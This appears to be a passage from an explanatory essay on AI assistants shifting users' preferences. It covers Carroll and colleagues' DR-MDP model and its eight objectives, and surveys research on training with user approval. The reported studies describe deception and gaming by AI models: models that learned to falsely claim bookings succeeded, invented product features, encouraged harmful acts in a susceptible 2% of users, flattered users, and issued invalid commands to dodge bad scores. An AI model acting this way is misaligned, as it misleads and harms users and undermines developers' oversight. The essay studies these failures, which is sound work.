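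But people who want a friend will expect different norms from people who want a secretary. The companies currently write most of these norms themselves, and they have a commercial interest in which ones they choose. A norm is easier to defend if the company publishes it with its reasons and outsiders can contest it, although public support alone wouldn't make it right.

#### Limits that users set

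An assistant could also let each person choose her own protection, as Alice did when she asked it to refuse her future orders. This avoids the charge of paternalism almost entirely, because she sets the standard herself. Ruth's neighbour could ask for a limit of an hour a night while Ruth asks for none.

People can remove their own limits when they most need them. British gambling regulation addresses this by requiring online operators to apply a lower deposit limit at once but wait at least 24 hours before raising one. If Alice's assistant worked this way, she could cancel her request when she was hungry on Tuesday evening, but she would have to wait until Wednesday to order the burger, when she might no longer want it. The delay would protect her from a craving, but not from the effects of a year of reassurance. It would not help Ruth, who never asked for a limit and doesn't want one.

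## Which preferences count once the assistant has changed them

Alice once asked her assistant to refuse her any fast food, and now she wants a burger. The assistant orders the burger if it goes by what she wants now, and refuses if it goes by what she wanted at the start. It could also go by what she will think in a year, but it has that year to influence her view. Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model to work out what an assistant would do under each of these rules and several others.

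In the model, the developer knows exactly how Alice would rate every action in every possible frame of mind. No real developer knows this, but the assumption means that any remaining difficulty can't be due to missing data about her.

### A model of a person who changes

Engineers often use a Markov decision process to describe a program that learns by trial and error. At each step, the program observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and the action affects which state comes next. The program looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest total reward on average over a number of steps called the horizon, H. The same reward function scores every step, so the standard model assumes that what counts as good never changes.

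Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption in their dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It has five parts:

- S is the set of states of the outside world, such as what Alice has in her fridge.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states that the person can be in. A cognitive state, θ, covers everything that affects how she rates things, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences.
- A is the set of actions open to the assistant, such as ordering a burger or soothing her.
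- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ and cognitive state θ′ when the assistant takes action a in state s and the person is in cognitive state θ. One action can therefore change both the world and the person.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that the person, in cognitive state θ, would give to action a when it takes the world from s to s′.

Each cognitive state has its own reward function, which can score any step, including steps the person lives through in a different state. For example, the reward function Alice has when she is worried can score a burger she will eat a year later, when she is contented.

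A policy is optimal with respect to a cognitive state θ if it earns the highest expected total when every step is scored by the preferences the person has in θ. Sometimes one policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach, and then it doesn't matter which state's preferences the assistant uses. If there is no such policy, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous.

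To define influence, they compare the assistant's policy, π, with an inaction policy, π_noop, which always does nothing. The person may change under inaction too, since people do. The assistant influences her if it alters the probabilities of the paths she could take through the cognitive states:

P(θ_0, θ_1, …, θ_(H−1) | π) ≠ P(θ_0, θ_1, …, θ_(H−1) | π_noop)

An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person, even as a side effect. For example, if a developer rewarded a program only for acting at random, and random actions happened to change people, the objective would still create an incentive for influence in this sense.

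### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The simplest example has one state of the world and two cognitive states. At each step, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which leaves him as his original self or returns him to it. He scores the two actions like this:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | +10 | −100 |
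| Converted Bob | −100 | +100 |

Before Bob believes in conspiracy theories, he wants the system never to show them to him, even if he comes to believe them. Once converted, he wants it always to show them, even if he stops believing. No policy is best by both the original and the converted Bob's scores, so the problem is normatively ambiguous and the developer has to choose which Bob's scores to add up.

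The developer could score each step by how Bob feels at that step. If R(θ, t) is the score that cognitive state θ gives to step t, this total is

real-time reward = R(θ_0, 0) + R(θ_1, 1) + … + R(θ_(H−1), H−1)

Final reward instead scores every step using θ_H, Bob's cognitive state at the end, and initial reward scores every step using θ_0, his state at the start. The table compares doing nothing with always showing him conspiracy theories, assuming he starts as his original self. Doing nothing earns 10 a step on all three measures because he never changes.

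| Steps | Doing nothing | Always influencing, real-time reward | Always influencing, final reward | Always influencing, initial reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 | −200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 | −300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | 1,000 | −1,000 |

Under real-time reward, converting Bob gives a reward of −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one. The total is higher than for doing nothing from the third step on, and 700 higher after ten steps. Bob's objection counts, but the enthusiasm the system produced in him outweighs it.

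Under final reward his objection doesn't count, so converting him increases the reward even in a single step. The reason for using final reward is that people often judge better with hindsight, but here the system determines which preferences he will have when he looks back.

The system leaves Bob alone under initial reward, which seems right. But if he already believed in conspiracy theories when the developer measured his preferences, the system would keep showing them to him and draw him back in if he drifted away. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also imagine a therapy chatbot trained on what its user Charlie wants at the start. If Charlie begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them even if he would later have questioned them. Measuring his preferences again might not help, because by then he may ask for more of the same.

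One could defend real-time reward by arguing that, if the numbers are right, Bob gains more than he loses. This assumes that a score of 100 from converted Bob is worth as much as a score of 100 from his original self. An example from Carroll and colleagues casts doubt on that assumption. A person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in her original state, and at 25 and 20 in her influenced state, so she prefers inaction in both. But over ten steps, inaction earns 50 in real-time reward, while influencing her until the last step earns 185, because she scores everything higher in the influenced state. Some people might accept this if the higher scores mean that she is much happier. But influencing her fails to satisfy her preferences, because it overrides the one preference she holds in both states.

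Original Bob could also try to protect himself by scoring the conversion at −1,000. But converted Bob could respond by raising his own scores, and nothing in the model would stop the two from making their scores more and more extreme.

### How far ahead the system plans

The size of Bob's numbers matters less than it seems. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about simple cases with two cognitive states, where nothing happens by chance and the person can't change back. If some policy earns a higher long-run average reward per step after influencing the person than any policy can earn without influencing her, then every policy that maximises real-time reward over a long enough horizon influences her.

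This is because converting someone causes a loss only once, while the gain continues. Bob can change back, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover him, but the same arithmetic applies. If converted Bob scored each conspiracy theory at only 11, one point more than original Bob gives to being left alone, the gain would make up for the loss after 112 steps, or less than four months at one step a day.

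This suggests keeping horizons short, which also prevents a system from learning some kinds of influence. If it takes 50 steps to change someone's mind, a system trained over 10 steps can't learn to do it. But a short horizon can also leave out the harm that influence does later. In the clickbait example, a misleading headline scores higher than ordinary news at first but leaves the reader disillusioned, which lowers the scores of later recommendations. A system that optimizes only one step ahead chooses clickbait. With a longer horizon, it shows ordinary news, except perhaps at the last step, when there are no later scores to lower.

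According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored optimizing its recommendations over longer time horizons, partly to avoid clickbait. They point out that a longer horizon might also let a recommender learn to build addictive habits in users, because the reward from those habits comes later. So a developer who lengthens the horizon to reduce clickbait could end up encouraging addictive habits.

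It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a video site picks each video by predicting how long the whole session will last, and keeps retraining its predictor on the results. Each round of retraining accounts for what the improved system will do next, so under mild assumptions the site gradually learns the same policy as a system with a long horizon, even though it seems to make one choice at a time.

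### The reluctant poet

Initial reward isn't safe even when the developer measures people's preferences before the assistant has influenced them, which prevents the assistant from raising its score by changing what they say later. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. If he does become a poet, he will hate it.

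If the assistant goes by Derek's initial scores, it should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he will rate each step of his new life at −10. It would be changing his preferences to satisfy the ones he started with. Carroll and colleagues note that the later unhappiness in examples like this can be made arbitrarily large.

They judge this outcome undesirable but allow that readers may disagree, and Parfit gives some reason to disagree. He asked whether a youthful desire to be a poet could still give him a reason to write after he had lost it. That desire hadn't been conditional on his continuing to have it. Most desires are conditional in this way. Someone who wants pizza tonight doesn't want it served to her next month whether or not she is hungry then. Alice's original request was more like the poet's ambition, because she made it specifically for times when she would want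 something else. So it isn't obvious that her request stopped counting when she changed her mind.

### Eight ways of choosing whose scores count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Besides real-time, final and initial reward, they consider a natural-shifts objective, which scores each step by the preferences the person would have had by then without the assistant. If Charlie would have begun to question his unhealthy thoughts in a year anyway, the chatbot should stop encouraging them by then. This avoids locking him into his first preferences, but it doesn't reward the chatbot for helping him sooner. It also doesn't help Derek, who would have kept his ambition if nobody had pushed him.

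A constrained version of real-time reward allows only policies under which the person's cognitive state develops just as it would have if the assistant had done nothing. Within that limit, the assistant can please her at each moment. But almost any useful conversation, including tutoring, changes what someone believes or feels, so the constraint would rule it out.

The myopic objective counts only reward from the current step, so it gives the assistant no reason to change users for the sake of later reward. But some influence increases reward immediately, as in the clickbait example.

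The developer can also pick one cognitive state, θ*, and judge everything by the preferences the person has in that state. Carroll and colleagues call this privileged reward. Reflective endorsement is a version of it, with an informed and thoughtful Alice as the judge. So is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004), which is based on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Someone still has to decide which state to privilege. Even a good choice can backfire, because the best way for the assistant to satisfy the preferences in θ* may be to move the person out of that state, as happens with Derek's ambition.

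The eighth objective, ParetoUD, requires the assistant's policy to score at least as high as inaction under every reachable cognitive state. The table gives all eight formulas and the best policy under each when the assistant plans several steps ahead. Bob, Derek and the news reader start in their original states, and ordinary news counts as inaction.

| Objective | What the assistant maximises | Bob | Derek | News reader |
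|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ R(θ_t, t) | Convert him | Leave him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final | Σ R(θ_H, t) | Convert him | Push him until the last step | News |
| Initial | Σ R(θ_0, t) | Leave him alone | Push him | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts | Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ under π_noop) × R(θ, t) | Leave him alone | Push him | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | Σ R(θ_t, t), using only policies that don't influence | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |
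| Myopic | R(θ_t, t) for the current step only | Leave him alone | Push him | Clickbait |
| Privileged | Σ R(θ*, t) | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
| ParetoUD | No total; the policy must be at least as good as π_noop for every θ, and no other such policy may be better for one θ and worse for none | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |

Final reward gives an odd result for Derek. The assistant pushes him to write and then stops at the last step, presumably so that he is ambitious again when he gives the final score.

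Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid every outcome in the table that Carroll and colleagues consider undesirable, but they do it by recommending inaction in all three cases. The examples show that none of the eight objectives is both safe and useful in general, but because they were designed to expose flaws, they don't indicate how often each objective would go wrong in practice.

### A veto for every possible self

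ParetoUD deserves a closer look because it doesn't require anyone to pick a favourite self. Let EU_θ(π) be the total that policy π would earn on average if θ scored every step. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ

The idea comes from game theory, where a deal is individually rational if nobody involved would do better by walking away. Inaction always passes this test, so the assistant must also choose a policy that is Pareto efficient among those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one self and at least as good for the rest. This second requirement prevents the assistant from choosing inaction when something better is available.

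For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The assistant can encourage either career or leave Taylor stuck. Taylor as a cook would prefer cooking, and Taylor as a teacher would prefer teaching, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst. The assistant may therefore encourage either career, even if this influences Taylor a great deal, and it doesn't have to settle which career is better.

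Few cases are this easy. Over ten steps, Bob's original self would score constant conspiracy theories at −1,000 and inaction at 100, so he would veto the conspiracy theories. Alice's original self would veto the soothing, and her later self would presumably veto an assistant that refused every burger. A single frank conversation about her health might pass if she would welcome it both before and after the change.

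The rule also gives a veto to selves that few people would trust. Suppose someone already believes a dangerous conspiracy theory and would go on believing it without help. An assistant that offered him good evidence against it would break the rule if he now hates being contradicted, even if he would later be grateful. Each additional kind of person the assistant could turn him into adds another veto. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very conservative, and suggest that if no action passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. That seems too strong for education or therapy, where people often seek help because they want to change something that part of them will defend.

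### The same numbers for Bob and Diana

Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged, but when she is energised, she wants nudges even for times when she will be tired and won't want them.

Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same numbers as Bob. When she is tired, she scores inaction at +10 and a nudge at −100, and when she is energised, she scores inaction at −100 and a nudge at +100. The actions also change her cognitive state in the same way as his. A formula that uses only these scores and changes must give the same result in both cases, so if it implies that the trainer should nudge Diana, it also implies that the other system should convert Bob.

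Many people would side with original Bob and with energised Diana. If they are right, no general formula of this kind can give the correct answer in both cases. Some may disagree about Diana, since she may be entitled to an evening on the couch. But the argument holds if any two cases have the same structure and different correct answers, and it would be surprising if no such pair existed.

Carroll and colleagues argue that nobody knows how to put different people's scores, or one person's scores at different times, on a common scale. If Bob and Diana each rate actions from −100 to +100, a developer can't infer that Bob's −100 is worse than Diana's, even if it seems obvious that Bob has more to lose from the conversion than Diana has from a nudge.

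A better reply is that the model leaves out the difference between the cases. Bob probably ends up with false beliefs, while Diana gets some exercise. The developer could record whether a system deceived someone and deduct points if it did. Bob's and Diana's cases could then be scored differently, but only because somebody had already decided that deception counts against an influence. The scores also don't cover how someone changes, so Alice can't object to reassurance as a way of losing her taste for salad. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Scoring the way someone changes would make the model more realistic, but someone would still have to decide what to do when original Alice and later Alice scored the same way of changing differently.

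### Weighing past, present and future selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise for decisions that will change what a person values. He suggests that she decide using a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. He calls this average her global utility and distinguishes it from her local utility, which reflects what she values at one time.

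Bob's example shows what the weights do. Suppose original Bob gets weight w and converted Bob gets the rest, 1 − w. The average score per step is then

always influencing: −100w + 100(1 − w) = 100 − 200w

doing nothing: 10w − 100(1 − w) = 110w − 100

Doing nothing wins only if w, the weight on Bob's original self, is more than about 0.65. With equal weights, the system converts him. If the conspiracy theories turned Bob into a fanatic who scored inaction at −1,000 and more conspiracy theories at +1,000, his original self would need a weight of about 0.95 for doing nothing to win. Like real-time reward, the average can favour one self simply because it feels more strongly, unless the developer finds a way to put the scores on a common scale.

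Pettigrew wrote about people making their own decisions. A woman deciding whether to have a child can choose how much weight to give to what she will value as a mother. When an assistant makes the decision, the weights have to come from the developer or the user, and the assistant may change the user's weights too. For example, original Bob might give converted Bob's preferences a weight of 0.1, while converted Bob might give them 0.9. Carroll and colleagues warn that reassessing the weights at each decision can lead to inconsistent plans. They also suspect double counting, because original Bob's score of −100 may already reflect how much he cares about becoming a happy conspiracy theorist. They still regard Pettigrew's framework as real progress, although L. A. Paul was not convinced by it.

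Sunstein's criterion is that nudges should leave people better off by their own judgement. Because an illegitimate nudge could itself make people judge it favourably afterwards, Pettigrew proposed in 2022 that they should judge it beneficial both before and after. ParetoUD extends this test to long sequences of actions and to every self the person could become.

Alice's assistant fails Pettigrew's test because her original self would have been horrified. The friend who keeps taking a reluctant woman to the opera until she loves it may pass, because the test uses her global judgement before the first visit. Even if she expects to be bored, she might already give some weight to the person who would love opera, and so agree that going is worthwhile. This makthe test less conservative than it looks. It seems a good rule for an assistant that can ask beforehand, since it uses the user's own weights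 before the assistant can change them.

### Preferences in layers

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) separate preferences into four layers instead of using a single cognitive state. The layers are short-term wants, practical goals, the commitments that make up a person's identity, and abstract values. In their model, an assistant's actions and interface design can change these layers as well as the outside world. They describe alignment as a control problem, in which developers regulate how a person's preferences develop over time instead of satisfying her current ones.

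The layers help with some of the cases. Derek's ambition belongs to his identity, while his dislike of a poet's life may be mostly a short-term desire for comfort or may go deeper. An assistant should respond differently in those two cases, but it can't tell from a single score of −10 which one it is facing. Lang's adviser faced a similar question when Dana said she no longer wanted to act.

Kanwal and Tran want a person's values to develop coherently, from good evidence, and in ways she endorses on reflection. They also want limits on manipulation, and they want her to keep power over her own choices when the future is uncertain. These conditions could distinguish Bob from Diana, since his new beliefs probably aren't based on good evidence and her wish to exercise could be. But they add standards of process and substance to the scores. The conditions can also conflict. Derek might endorse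 his ambition on reflection and still have fewer choices after years as a poet. The developer would then have to decide which condition matters more.

Kanwal and Tran's work also casts doubt on inaction as a neutral point of comparison. Drawing on research in psychology and design, they argue that any system that structures people's interactions makes some actions easier and others harder. If Alice asks what to eat and the assistant says nothing, she may take its silence as permission, or order from the first app she sees. Carroll and colleagues admit that inaction is hard to define in practice. In the clickbait example, they count showing the news that readers vote up as inaction, and call that choice somewhat arbitrary. The definition matters most for ParetoUD, because changing it could change which policies pass.

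Asking people what they want can change their preferences too. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people judged a medical treatment more favourably when they heard how many patients survived than when they heard how many died, although the numbers were equivalent. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. If Taylor picks cooking almost at random, Taylor may soon prefer it. A developer who measures preferences to give each self its proper weight may therefore help create one of those selves.

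An assistant can still treat people decently as their preferences change. Carroll and colleagues point out that people help friends whose preferences change, even with no theory of which self should prevail. Societies also hold elections even though theorists have proved that no voting rule has every desirable property. A friend who saw Alice ordering burgers could remind her of what she had said, ask whether she had changed her mind, and then let her eat the burgers.

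Developers choose between these objectives even if they never think about preference change, because their training methods determine whose scores count. Carroll and colleagues liken a recommender that learns from clicks over a long session to one that maximises real-time reward, since each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. An assistant trained on people's ratings is harder to classify. If each word counts as a step, the training resembles final reward, because the rater judges the whole reply after reading it, but if each reply counts as a step, the training is myopic.

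## What assistants learn when they are rewarded for user approval

However one counts the steps, the reply has already affected the person who rates it. If θ(x) is her state of mind after reading reply x, the developer records

rating = R(θ(x), x)

A user's rating of a reply can rise because the reply is better or because reading it changed how she rates. Suppose Alice asks whether her diet is harming her. A frank answer leaves her worried, and she gives it 6 out of 10. She would have given a soothing answer 3 if someone had described it to her beforehand, but once it has soothed her, she gives it 9. The training algorithm receives a 6 and a 9 and makes soothing answers more likely, although six of the nine points come from the change in Alice. Carroll and colleagues defined this incentive for influence, which works even if the assistant has no plan to influence her.

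Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied how a chatbot trained for user approval can influence people's choices through false beliefs. Their chatbot advised simulated shoppers on three products whose features only the chatbot could see. A shopper who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought a product without the feature she needed scored −1. Otherwise, her score was the cheapest suitable product's price divided by the price she paid, so paying $500 when a suitable one cost $400 scored 0.8. When the researchers trained the chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation, satisfaction rose but the average score fell below zero, which means shoppers did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. In one case, the chatbot said that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

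Liang and colleagues then simulated what happened after the purchase and showed the rater the result before asking for a rating. Satisfaction and the shoppers' scores now rose together. This works because a shopper who needed 8K resolution still needs it when the box arrives. Hindsight doesn't help in the same way with Alice, because the soothing changed what she wants.

### Training on simulated users

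Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave an early controlled demonstration of what this incentive can produce. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training, and repeated four steps:

1. The model replied to simulated users in 160 different situations. Another language model, usually a second copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, played the users.
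2. The simulator rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view.
3. The researchers counted the top sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. They trained the model on these labels with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that learns from separate good and bad examples and doesn't need side-by-side comparisons. The next round used the updated model.

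They did this in four kinds of conversation, each of which gave users a reason to reward a bad reply.

| Environment | What earned high ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a user's wish to drink, gamble, steal or do something else harmful | Encourage the wish and leave out the consequences |
| Booking assistance | News that a booking had worked, although the booking tool always failed out of the user's sight | Claim success, talk the user out of the trip, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
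| Action advice | A good experience after trying something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time | Leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Williams and colleagues got similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models, including one that was more than three times the size of the original model.

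### A susceptible minority

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad replies. That is especially unrealistic for therapy talk, because many people with a drinking problem would appreciate hearing a hard truth. So Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy-talk experiment with a mixture of users. In the most extreme version, only 2% were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the rest were independent and rewarded sound advice. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and to advise everyone else properly.

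The model told the two groups apart using background notes about each user, similar to those an assistant keeps in its memory. The result held even when the notes didn't label a user as gullible. Treating the two groups differently earns the highest total rating. Paid raters are harder to exploit this way because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply.

Williams and colleagues first tried to reduce the harmful behaviour by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data, but this did little. They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but in booking assistance the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead discouraged people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this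 weather. This is harder for a judge to catch because a considerate travel agent might ask the same thing.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little or no change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original. Adding safety examples improved the scores, but the model still encouraged harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model produces its replies, but a developer can't assume the stated concern is real.

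### How far the simulations reach

Williams and colleagues specified in the simulator's instructions what each user would like. Their experiments therefore show the effect of training on such feedback, but not how many people give it. They say it is unrealistic for a booking tool to always fail or for harmful actions to reliably turn out well, and that they wanted to show what can emerge rather than how often it does. They didn't test real users, partly because it would be unethical to encourage people to drink or steal.

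The experiments also don't show lasting changes in what anyone wants. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "feedback tampering" for cases where a system changes people more deeply, for example by altering their preferences. Their model exploited weaknesses that the simulated users already had.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) later found less uniform results in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They adapted three of the environments and trained 11 models in them, with half of the simulated users susceptible. They then measured how much more harmfully each model treated susceptible users than the others. In therapy talk, larger models showed a smaller gap, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and gap (−1 would mean the gap always shrank as size grew). In action advice and political questions, the gap grew with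 size, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72. Eshuijs and colleagues traced the reversal to details of the set-up, such as whether the instructions told the model to act as a therapist.

The training method Eshuijs and colleagues used also made harmful behaviour less likely to develop. It compared five replies to the same message, so it could reinforce a harmful reply only if the model already gave such replies fairly often. Williams and colleagues had picked the extremes from 160 conversations, so their method could reinforce rare replies too. Eshuijs and colleagues also found that models could earn high ratings safely, for example by improving their tone. So rewarding approval doesn't always lead to manipulation, but the outcome depends on details that a developer might not think to check.

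The same incentive exists outside advice. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the models were instructed to be truthful.

### Sycophancy that ratings didn't cause

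Some researchers suspect that sycophancy comes mainly from the earlier stages of training, on large amounts of text and then on examples of good replies, rather than from rewards for approval. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models after each stage, using three measures of sycophancy. Before any preference training, the models scored at least 92% as high as they did after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), one team had earlier found sycophancy in models trained only on text, but the finding didn't hold for OpenAI's models.

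People's preference for agreeable replies is also modest. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human preferences and separated cases where the user was right from cases where she wasn't. In the collection with the largest effect, people chose the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, and the rest were ties. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where agreeing was appropriate.

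But the collections differed sharply when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote for the better of two replies, the more agreeable reply led by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to study diverse values, it trailed by 2.3 points. So whether training on approval rewards flattery depends partly on whom the developer asks and what it asks them.

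*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) helps reconcile these findings. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method Ouyang and colleagues used.) It proves that preference training increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the model's high-scoring replies before that training. If they aren't, the theorem gives no reason to expect an increase. So Yang and colleagues may be right about ordinary preference training while Williams and colleagues are right about repeated training on the reactions of susceptible users.

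### What developers found with real users

Developers who train on real users' reactions have reported milder problems. When Han and colleagues rewarded Meta's assistant for replies likely to receive a heart, it began to say goodbye too often. Users gave hearts to about one reply in a thousand, often at the end of a friendly conversation. Replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. In the version trained hardest for hearts, the share of replies with "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and some conversations consisted of repeated farewells. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without that reward.

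This is almost the reverse of what companion apps do when they try to stop people from leaving, and it shows that rewarding approval can work against engagement. It probably did little harm. More worryingly, the model that predicted hearts sometimes gave lower scores to proper refusals, because users rarely give a refusal a heart. Han and colleagues used a separate safety score to counteract this and concluded that developers have to limit the weight they give to hearts.

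The programming company Cursor trains its coding model on how users respond to it, and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that one round of improvements reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and increased the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28%. But the model found ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor was discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one whenever it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor corrected the reward in both cases.

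Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is harder to get away with when the users are real, since people who need working code will object when they don't get it. That is plausible for code, although Cursor caught the clarifying questions through its own monitoring. Alice has no similar way to check a soothing reply, because a reply that makes her feel better seems to have worked.

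### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure with real users is OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o. The update combined a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to memory, fresher data, and other changes. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and in its two accounts it doesn't mention any experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

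Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI says that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since found a broad effect in tests of 14 models. Placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it required for a release measured sycophancy. Users in the A/B test liked the update and were more likely to come back daily, according to four employees cited in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

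OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some expert testers were more concerned about tone and style. In Hill and Valentino-DeVries's somewhat different account, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and three employees said the team had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI had a warning from its own experts but released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

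OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. One jokingly asked about opening a café for soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model. The restoration took about a day.

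OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to give more weight to its testers' impressions, and to block a release over bad behaviour even if A/B tests looked good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers. In its other account, OpenAI said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily and let users choose among several personalities. It didn't promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it considers useful in many cases.

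The pressure to please users continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version was also among those Sam Altman had called too sycophantic. In August OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

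### Approval and complaint

The episode shows that the judgements OpenAI collected before the release were a poor guide. It doesn't show that users can't judge an assistant, because the people who complained about the update were users, as were those who liked it in the trial. The A/B test recorded ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. Once the update was public, people could compare their conversations and notice that ChatGPT was praising everyone. Their complaints came closer than a thumbs-up to showing whether users endorsed the update on reflection.

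But the people who complained may not have been typical. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe them as OpenAI's most vocal users, and the reaction to GPT-5 suggests that others valued the warmth. The flattering version might have won a vote among users. A process standard still gives a reason to withdraw it, because people learn nothing about their own ideas from praise that every idea receives. The episode provides less evidence about preference shifts, since the update was public for only a few days and neither of OpenAI's accounts reports measuring whether it changed what users wanted.

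Complaints also worked here because the flattery was obvious and reached people who disliked it. In the experiment with 2% susceptible users, the other 98% received good advice and had no reason to complain, while the susceptible users gave high ratings to the harmful replies they received.

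## How user approval compares with effects on users

Experiments with simulated users can't show how often real people approve of replies that are bad for them. Researchers have to measure real users' approval alongside some effect on those users. They have studied effects such as willingness to apologise after a quarrel and sadness at losing a chatbot, and approval doesn't relate to all of them in the same way.

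### Advice about a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what they call social sycophancy in AI advice on personal conflicts. A model is socially sycophantic when it affirms a user's actions or self-image, whether or not it agrees with what the user says. For example, if a woman writes that she thinks she did something wrong and the model replies that she did what was right for her, it flatters her by contradicting her.

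Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, 11,587 queries and had another language model judge whether each reply affirmed what the user had done or planned to do. On ordinary requests for advice, the models affirmed users' actions about 49% more often than people did. Another 2,000 queries came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. Readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all of these posts, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. On statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models affirmed the act 47% of the time.

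The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the example of someone who hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply described the person's intention to clean up as "commendable" and the lack of bins as unfortunate.

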